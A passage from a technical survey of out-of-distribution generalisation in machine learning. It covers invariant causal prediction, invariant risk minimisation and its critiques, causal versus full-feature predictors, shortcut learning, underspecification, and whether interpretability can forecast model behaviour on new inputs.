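An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. If the sensor breaks and always reads zero, for example, the third equation becomes "sensor reading = 0". Every intervention creates a new distribution, and therefore a new environment. The table shows the best linear prediction of grease in two environments that differ only in v.

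| Prediction uses | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| oil | 1 | 1 |
| sensor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| oil and sensor | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on oil, the direct cause, is the same in both. It is also much less accurate. When v is 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both inputs. But if the sensor breaks and always reads zero, the combined rule's error rises to 18, and if the sensor sticks at 1,000, it exceeds 800,000. The oil rule's error stays at 10 in both cases.

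Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain why a target's relation to its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables. An equation determines the target from its direct causes and independent noise. Intervening on another variable may change how often each value of the causes occurs, but it doesn't change the equation or the noise. The target therefore has the same distribution as before for any given values of its direct causes.

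This argument assumes that nobody intervenes on the target itself, as a household would by buying non-stick plates that hold less grease. It also assumes that the prediction uses all the target's direct causes. If cheese makes plates greasy too and the robot has no record of it, the relation between oil and grease will differ in a home where the oiliest dishes also contain the most cheese.

### Finding causes by looking for invariance

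Peters and colleagues turned this argument into a method called invariant causal prediction. It tests every subset of the available variables and keeps each one whose relation to the target appears to be the same in all environments. It then returns only the variables found in every subset it kept. If "oil" and "oil and room temperature" pass the test and no other subset does, the method returns only oil.

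If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an invariant subset, the answer has at least a 95% chance of containing only direct causes. This is because the full set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and as long as it passes, no variable outside it can belong to every subset that passed. The answer may still leave out some direct causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the method returns no variables.

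The method is hard to apply to photographs. Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, and a pixel is not a plausible cause of anything. The basic version of the method also requires the noise in the target to stay the same across environments. In the example above, v affects the noise in the grease, so the method would reject even oil.

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid these problems. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total risk,

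Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments e,

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately. A representation that includes the background fails this condition, because the best weight for grass differs between countries. A representation of the animal's shape can pass.

Checking the condition exactly is too hard for a large network, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. It fixes w at 1 and minimises

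Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would reduce the risk in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the outputs would not reduce the risk in any of them. The number λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

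| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on uncoloured digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the relation between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) came close to the accuracy of a model that never saw colour. The result is strong evidence that the idea can work when its assumptions hold. They held here by design, because the experiment kept the relation between shape and label constant and varied the relation between colour and label.

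### Where invariance methods fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model of data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) recovers the invariant rule only if there are more training environments than varying features.

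Suppose photographs of cows and camels contain two unreliable clues, grass and fences. Each is a number with a positive average for cows and the negative of that average for camels, and the amount of noise is the same everywhere. In one country the averages for cows are 1 for grass and 2 for fences, and in another they are 2 and 1. Neither clue is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both countries, so the best way to use the sum is the same in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition, and because it improves accuracy in training, IRM will use it. A third country where both averages are 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would average 2 there. Photographs may contain thousands of unreliable clues, so ruling out such combinations may take thousands of environments, which few datasets have.

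Adding environments does not solve the problem if the model can be non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs like those in training and all the features on other inputs. Its penalty is tiny because it differs from the correct rule on almost none of the training data. In an environment that differs enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input, and if the unreliable clues reverse, it is almost always wrong. The construction resembles Goodman's "grue", with environments in place of dates. The result shows that IRM's objective cannot exclude such a predictor, but not that training would produce it.

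*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes environments with only two yes-or-no features in which the penalty used in the practical version of IRM leads to a worse predictor than ordinary training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM with ordinary training and seven other methods under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also worked on the original IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. They trained 45,900 networks, holding out each environment in turn for testing and choosing settings such as λ in three different ways.

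| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary / IRM | Average of seven datasets: ordinary / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| each training environment in turn | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| images from the test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers chose its settings using the test environment, which a developer could not do. Choosing settings with held-out images from the training environments favours those that let a model use colour, because using colour improves its score on those images. With any of the three ways of choosing settings, no method's average beat that of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing the settings is part of the learning problem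 and needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

IRM may also have had little to correct in the other six datasets. Moving from photographs to cartoons changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated this. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture is a cause of the label, so their relation should already be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of learning it.

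### Do causes predict better in real data?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. They sorted each task's features by their relation to the target, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner instead of an algorithm. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes. They labelled obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure "anti-causal" because diabetes raises the risk of it.

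In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes of the target, in both the original and the new domain. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal models. Adding the target's effects to its causes improved accuracy in the new domain. Methods such as IRM did no better than ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

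Testing a model that uses only the features the researchers were confident were causes is somewhat unfair to causal models. For predicting deaths in hospital, there were only 5 such features among 7,491, and a model limited to them will miss a great deal. But the broader set of 1,445 arguably causal features also did worse than the full set, so the small number of features cannot fully explain why the causal models did worse.

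Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory. A predictor based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, but other predictors can do better under milder shifts. They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

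Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features labelled causal were not stable. In the income task, for example, the relation of income to race and place of birth differed considerably between domains, while many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to the target. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables influenced both the features and the target. A third possibility is that the mechanism itself differs between domains. For example, the same qualification may raise incomes more in one place than in another.

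They support their reply with a synthetic example, in which the target is

y = ax + s·br + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the features labelled non-causal, and s is 1 in training but may flip to −1 in testing. Suppose a = b = 1, there is a single r, and x, r and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. A model that uses both features learns to predict x + r. If s flips, its error is −2r plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. A model that uses only x omits r's contribution, whatever its sign, so its mean squared error is always 1 + 1 = 2.

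The example is flawed because its equation computes y from r, which makes r a direct cause of y by the definition of a structural causal model. Flipping s therefore changes the equation for y, which the theory assumes stays fixed. If the weight on x had flipped instead, the model based on x would have had an error of 6. The example therefore shows that stable features predict better than unstable ones, whether or not they are causes.

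Making r an effect of y fixes this. Let y = x + noise and r = s·y + noise, again with variances of 1. In training, the best prediction of y from both features is (x + r)/2.

| Equations | Features used | Error when s = 1 | Error when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, with r in the equation for y | x | 2 | 2 |
| original, with r in the equation for y | x and r | 1 | 5 |
| repaired, with r as an effect of y | x | 1 | 1 |
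| repaired, with r as an effect of y | x and r | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In the repaired version, the model with both features remains the better one until s falls below about 0.38, so the relation between the target and its effect must lose more than 60% of its strength before the model that ignores the effect does better. Machlanski and colleagues make the same general point about the strength of the shift, and this point fits the results of Nastl and Hardt well if real shifts are usually smaller than this. But the example uses invented data, so it does not meet their request for a real dataset on which causal methods do better.

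### When a few cases from the new setting are available

A developer often has a handful of labelled cases from the new setting and could use them to decide which features to trust. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when causal knowledge helps with this choice. In their example, a target has two causes and two effects. In the new setting, both causes and one effect shift by an amount t, while the other effect keeps its relation to the target. The table gives the risk (mean squared error) of three models trained on plentiful data from the old setting. The last column is 1 divided by the gap between the risks of the second and third models.

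| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and the stable effect | All features | 1 / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.493 | 150 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.2 |

The model that uses only the causes is never the best of the three. Its risk stays constant under this shift, but including the stable effect halves that risk and also keeps it constant. For small shifts, the model that uses all the variables does best.

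Finding the stable features from old data alone can fail badly. Suppose the old data come from two environments that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction then returns that cause and leaves out the second. Because the second cause also shifts in the new setting, its model's risk grows without limit as t increases. IRM selects the model that uses all the features, and that model's risk also grows without limit.

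A few labelled cases from the new setting can prevent this. Kostin and colleagues give a procedure that discards candidate models as new cases show them to be worse. To choose reliably between two candidates, it needs a number of new cases inversely proportional to the gap between their risks, plus a minimum that depends on the number of features. If one candidate is nearly perfect, the procedure can match it without the ever-growing number of new cases that learning from the new setting alone would require. Large shifts make the choice easier because they widen the gap between stable and unstable models.

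They also prove that no method can do substantially better. If there are too few new cases for the size of the gap, those cases look almost the same whichever candidate is better. For some pairs of distributions, every algorithm then has a substantial chance of incurring extra risk of at least an eighth of the gap, even with unlimited old data. At t = 1.2, a developer with a dozen new cases therefore cannot expect to benefit from knowing which effect is stable. The choice between the two models also matters little here, since the wrong one would add less than 0.01 to the risk.

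The theory covers linear models and needs a list of candidates that includes a good one. In an experiment on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no subset, probably because many unrecorded variables affected the genes. The researchers therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes, as they would with no causal knowledge.

### Must a robust agent know the causes?

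The results so far concern whether causal knowledge is enough for generalisation. Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether it is necessary in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts, an observer who saw its decisions under all of those shifts could use them to reconstruct a causal model of the agent's environment.

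The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot must label a plate "dirty" or "clean" and scores a point for each correct label. Under some intervention, such as switching to a new recipe, plates are dirty with probability p. We tell the robot that the household uses the new recipe with probability q and that otherwise the plate is certainly clean. The chance that the plate is dirty is then q × p, so the best label changes from "clean" to "dirty" when q × p passes one half. If the robot switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. We can therefore work out the recipe's effect on the plates from the robot's choices alone. With enough such mixtures, the same method recovers the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, including variables the robot cannot observe.

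The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its score. This holds for labelling a plate but not for washing one. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.
- The best decision is not the same under every possible distribution.
- The agent does well under every local intervention on the environment's variables and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable according to its own value only, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
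- The relations between the variables are not finely balanced in a way that hides some of them from the score.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that isn't told about the shift needs at least as much to handle it. Decisions slightly worse than optimal are still enough to recover an approximate causal model, though it may miss weak causal relations. When the shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, a complete causal model is enough to find the best decision under any of these shifts.

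For this class of shifts, generalising and having a causal model are equivalent. But "having" a causal model means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as one. The theorem does not show that the agent stores anything resembling a causal diagram or reasons with it. The set of shifts is also enormous, and a model that does well in one new hospital, like those Nastl and Hardt tested, need not satisfy the third assumption. Its success therefore does not imply that it has learned what causes what.

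### How far causality restates generalisation

If the new cases can come from any intervention that leaves the target's own mechanism alone, the causal definition and the worst-case definition agree. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is then invariant exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and exactly when it uses only the target's direct causes. This helps define out-of-distribution generalisation, because a robot's designers can specify a whole family of kitchens by naming the one equation that will not change, instead of listing every kitchen in which the robot must work.

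Invariance and causality differ when the family of shifts is smaller. A model then needs a relation that is stable under those particular shifts, and an effect of the target can provide one, as it did in Kostin's example. Some stable relations are not naturally causal. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which links pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment without making any of them the cause of the others. They also regard invariance as the more useful idea for images, because causes operate between the objects in a scene and not between pixels.

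The definitions also differ when the target's mechanism changes or when the input contains none of the target's direct causes. The robot that sees only marks is an example of the second case, because marks are an effect of dirt. If it could use only direct causes, it would have to predict "always dirty" or "always clean", and both rules have a higher worst-case risk across the four kitchens than "marked means dirty".

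## Explanation as a forecast of behaviour on new cases

Invariance methods try to train a model that relies on stable relations. A developer who already has a trained model may want to know which relations it relies on. If the dish-washing team discovered that its network labels plates by their visible marks, the team could predict many mistakes in a kitchen with patterned crockery before sending a robot there. On one view, explanations of models are useful because they let people predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

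Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, defend a version of this view. They hold a claim about a model's internal workings to the standards of a scientific hypothesis. It must be falsifiable, hold in repeated runs and on different kinds of input, and predict something nobody has yet observed. Claims that meet these standards would provide information that test scores don't, because two models with the same score can reach their answers in very different ways.

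A model can have a good explanation and still fail to generalise. The explanation "it labels plates by their marks", for example, is useful to the team because it predicts a failure. Explainability and generalisation are therefore different properties, although an explanation can be evidence about how far a model will generalise.

### What else explanations are for

People also want explanations of decisions that a model has already made. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know whether the bank's model used the wrong income figure, even if the bank never uses the model again. A complaint about the figure involves a kind of forecast, since it implies that the model would have answered differently with the right one. But the applicant deserves a new decision because the figure was wrong, and no forecast of the model's behaviour can establish that.

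Responsibility depends even less on forecasts. If a medical model misses a tumour, an inquiry will ask who chose and checked the training data and what they could have known. Someone could predict every output of the model and still be unable to answer these questions.

Scientists often want to understand the subject that a model was trained on, rather than the model itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, observe that many fields have preferred linear models, whose coefficients researchers can interpret, even when other models predict better. Forecasting a model's behaviour is therefore only one purpose of explanation, though it is the one most directly relevant to generalisation.

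### The source tag and other shortcuts

The best-known example of an explanation that exposed a bad rule comes from Lapuschkin and his co-authors. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the person's face.

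The researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image features. Both recognised horses with high accuracy on test images. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output score f(x) among the d input values:

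R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

Each R is the contribution of one value, and a heatmap of the contributions shows which parts of the image raised the score. These parts were the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they were mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming their source.

The researchers tested predictions from this explanation on altered images. When they cut out the source tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Other researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

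Lapuschkin and colleagues found a flaw in the neural network too, using a program they wrote to group similar heatmaps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the images square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps themselves.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many such failures come from shortcuts, which they define as rules that work on new examples from the training distribution but fail on systematically different ones. They demonstrated this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement. When the researchers varied the positions, it did no better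 than guessing, which showed that it had learned location instead of shape.

At least three rules fitted the training pictures. They could be sorted by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data could not show which rule people wanted. Geirhos and his co-authors acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort the pictures by location would consider the shape rule the shortcut.

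Geirhos and colleagues also point out that networks that rely on shortcuts often generalise widely. Standard image networks confidently labelled an abstract pattern "guitar", although it looked nothing like the photographs they had trained on. They therefore describe the problem as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction". This is a useful correction to definitions that mention only a change of distribution, because a system can apply the wrong rule to very unfamiliar inputs.

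### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. This suggests that a flaw in the data is not the whole cause of a shortcut. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters, among other things. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

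| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much. Within each group, the researchers found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. This is compatible with the straight-line relationships that Miller and colleagues found across models whose ordinary accuracy differs widely. Such a line would predict nearly the same result for all fifty networks because their ordinary accuracy is nearly the same.

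Average accuracy can hide further differences. The ResNet-50 networks had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, but a typical pair gave different answers to 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

The problem also appeared in a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions that differed only in how the last stage of training began varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them matched confidence to accuracy about equally well on the four familiar camera types, but differed greatly from each other in this respect on the unfamiliar one.

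D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour a bad rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A model that ignores the ink will be less accurate on such photographs, so ordinary training favours models that use it. When a task is underspecified, a good rule and several bad ones have the same test score, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the network learns. A developer could then choose the good rule without losing test accuracy, but would need some way to recognise it. An explanation could help if the networks differ internally in ways that reveal how they will behave on new inputs.

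### Forecasting from a model's internals

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". In training, every "true" string was properly nested, like (()), and every "false" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, like )(, so a model that counted would answer "true" and one that checked the nesting would answer "false".

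All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, while 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time. The others fell in between.

The researchers tried to predict these differences from how the models processed familiar strings. A transformer's attention heads control how much information each position takes from the others. In some models, a head consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Checking nesting requires this information, so the researchers expected these models to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head answered "false" to most of the new strings. Of the models that answered this way, 68% had such a head.

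A stricter test compared this forecast with others on models that were not used to fit any of them. Each forecast's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used for the forecast | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
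| presence of a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models trained with the same settings were available, knowing how the researchers had trained a model gave a better forecast than looking inside it. Looking inside gave the better forecast when the settings were new, though it was less accurate than it had been with familiar settings.

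In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn English statements into questions. Some moved the first auxiliary verb to the front and others moved the main auxiliary, a difference that appeared only in new kinds of sentence. An attention pattern again helped slightly to predict which rule a model followed. Based on the reported figures, the forecast was right for about 72% of the models, while predicting the main-auxiliary rule for all of them would have been right for about 67%.

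Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads that predicted the behaviour caused it. They made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of nesting head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In the language models, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference.

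A pattern can therefore support a forecast without causing the behaviour, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Li and her co-authors accept this because they aim to predict what a model does, not to describe its true mechanism. But a developer who wanted to strengthen the nesting rule would be wrong to strengthen every head associated with it.

Causes seem to matter more for predicting whether a particular answer is correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on tasks that included judging whether an item's price lay between two amounts. They located where the model stored the results of the comparisons by copying internal values from one prompt to another and checking that the answer changed as expected. To assess the answer to a new prompt, they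 copied the value stored for that prompt into prompts the model had answered correctly. If this produced the answer that the value implied, they took it as a sign that the model was using its usual method and was probably right.

On familiar prompts, this causal method scored 0.907, lower than the 0.955 for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. These scores use the same scale as before, but for right and wrong answers instead of models. When the researchers changed the currency format, the classifier's score fell to 0.627, while the causal method still scored 0.856. The causal method did best on eight of ten shifts across five tasks.

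For one task with longer prompts, the causal method was a worse guide than the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. It had no advantage over that probability on familiar exam questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew only part of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues also chose shifts that left the correct procedure unchanged, so their results do not cover cases where the usual procedure gives the wrong answer.

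### What determines the mechanism

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, examined how training data affect both a model's mechanism and its success on new cases. They gave their models three arbitrary symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, then had them complete a second example of the same pattern. A model could learn the abstract roles A and B, or which symbols usually fill each role.

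To detect abstract roles, the researchers replaced a model's average internal representation of one role with that of the other. They then measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changed to the one the opposite pattern requires. The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With two patterns, it was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 symbols and close to 100% for 500 or more. Using ten patterns raised the rate for 100 symbols to 95%.

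The researchers then tied symbols to roles, so that some appeared only as A in training and others only as B. As the proportion of tied symbols rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, although the models were still nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind. When the researchers reversed the roles, models with a small vocabulary and fully tied symbols failed, but those with a larger vocabulary succeeded however many symbols were tied. Even plain networks without attention depended on the data in the same way.

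This is good evidence that diverse data can produce both an abstract mechanism and broader generalisation. It is weaker evidence that the flip rate can forecast generalisation, because someone who knew how diverse the data were might predict the result equally well without examining the model's internals. The study of bracket models shows why it matters to compare forecasts based on internals with forecasts based on the training data.

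A mechanism may also be short-lived. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested open language models at successive points in their initial training. In one test, the model sees sums whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout.

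Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which ones prevail. Their tests measure answers, so they show that behaviour changes more directly than they show why. The results rule out some simpler accounts, since a single training step hardly affected them and averaging five versions reduced the swings without removing them. An explanation of one version may therefore be wrong about the next. It may also not carry over between tasks. With labels deliberately reversed, the correlation in performance was only 0.43 between two collections of film reviews and below 0.1 between judging sentiment and judging topic.

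### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Many explanations replace a network with a simpler version that people can understand. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simpler version still matches the original on new inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They simplified one attention head by keeping only the few combinations of its numbers that varied most. With only four combinations, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

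The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example of how this happens. Keeping two combinations was enough to recover an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance level until the researchers kept at least four.

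A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone using it to predict the original's accuracy on that test would have guessed too high. Similar gaps appeared in models trained on Java code, where simplifying one head preserved 75% of the original's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages.

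Explanations based on a single internal feature can fail in the same way. Lee and her co-authors cite a feature, identified from chat conversations, that was associated with refusing requests but did not work as expected when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on those data, but only the first would indicate that the model infers gender from profession. This is the problem of "green" and "grue" applied to explanations. Lee and her co-authors judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three of their standards.

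High accuracy does not guarantee a stable explanation. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) found no significant relationship between accuracy and the stability of explanations for any of the classification methods it compared.

Even a perfect description of a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can lead to a wrong forecast for new ones. In the bracket study, 18 single-layer models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about half of the "false" ones. Their behaviour was like "quus" in that it followed one rule on familiar cases and another on new ones.

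An explanation that predicts behaviour is thus a hypothesis about the model, and it must generalise as well. Suppose someone explains the robot's network by the rule "marked means dirty". As in the proof of the domain-adaptation bound, the rate at which the two disagree limits how far their risks can differ on any distribution:

|risk of the network − risk of the rule| ≤ rate of disagreement.

In the kitchen with patterned crockery, the rule has a risk of 0.45. If the network disagrees with the rule on 2% of the plates there, the network's risk is between 0.43 and 0.47. If they disagree on 20%, the network's risk could be between 0.25 and 0.65. A low rate of disagreement in the training kitchens does not show which case applies.

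Checking an explanation is easier than checking a model in that it does not require correct labels. The team can run the network on unlabelled photographs from the new kitchen and count how often it departs from the rule. The team has to assume that the explanation still holds for kitchens that nobody has photographed, where a forecast would be most useful.

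## Describing in words what should carry over

A team can ask for a robot that washes dishes in any kitchen, but nobody has formally defined which kitchens and dishes that request covers. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, Jang proposes that a language model could serve as the missing definition. He compares the problem to recognising pictures of cats. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and the best formal definition available is a neural network trained on many human labels. Jang suspects that generalisation is similar, and that a model trained on how people use language would be a better guide than any formula to what should carry over.

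He claims that "the structure of language is the structure of generalization". He also bets that developers can take a network already trained on text and "bolt on" its ability to generalise by connecting it to a robot or an image system. This engineering approach could work even if the claim about language is false, so the two need separate tests.

### Five aspects of compositionality

Jang bases his account of the structure of language on *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019). Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The paper introduces a test for each of five aspects of compositionality. The table pairs these tests with Jang's examples of a block-stacking robot, which he takes from a survey of reinforcement learning.

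| Type | What the test checks | Block-stacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | whether a model can combine familiar parts that never occurred together in training | stacking blocks in a new arrangement |
| Productivity | whether it can handle longer sequences than those in training | stacking more blocks than in training |
| Substitutivity | whether its answer stays the same when a synonym replaces a part | stacking blocks of a new colour, since colour does not affect how they stack |
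| Localism | whether it works out each part independently of the surrounding whole | stacking two nearby blocks in the same way wherever the distant ones are |
| Overgeneralisation | whether it applies a rule even to the exceptions | after training on cubes, not stacking a cylinder as if it were a cube |

The test and the example in the last row do not match, because Jang changed the definition. When a child says "goed" instead of "went", Hupkes and colleagues take the mistake as evidence that the child has learned the rule that "-ed" forms the past tense. Jang uses "overgeneralisation" to mean handling the exceptions correctly. In his example, a model trained on "lived", "laughed" and "loved" should produce "broke" and not "breaked". But nothing in those three examples indicates that "break" is irregular. A learner that answers "breaked" has continued the pattern, and its answer is wrong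 only because English speakers say "broke".

Localism raises a different problem, which is that ordinary language often isn't local. In the artificial language that Hupkes and colleagues devised, the command "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means that the model should swap the first and last letters of F G H, write I J twice and join the results, which gives H G F I J I J. In a localism test, the model has to process the two halves separately before joining them, and the researchers check whether its answer changes. Arithmetic is local in this sense, because 5 can always replace (2 + 3). But even when two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, replacing one with the other after "Peter thinks that" can make a true statement false, because Peter may not have noticed that they are equivalent. Hupkes and colleagues therefore call the local view of natural language highly controversial,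 which makes localism a strange choice for a basic structure of language.

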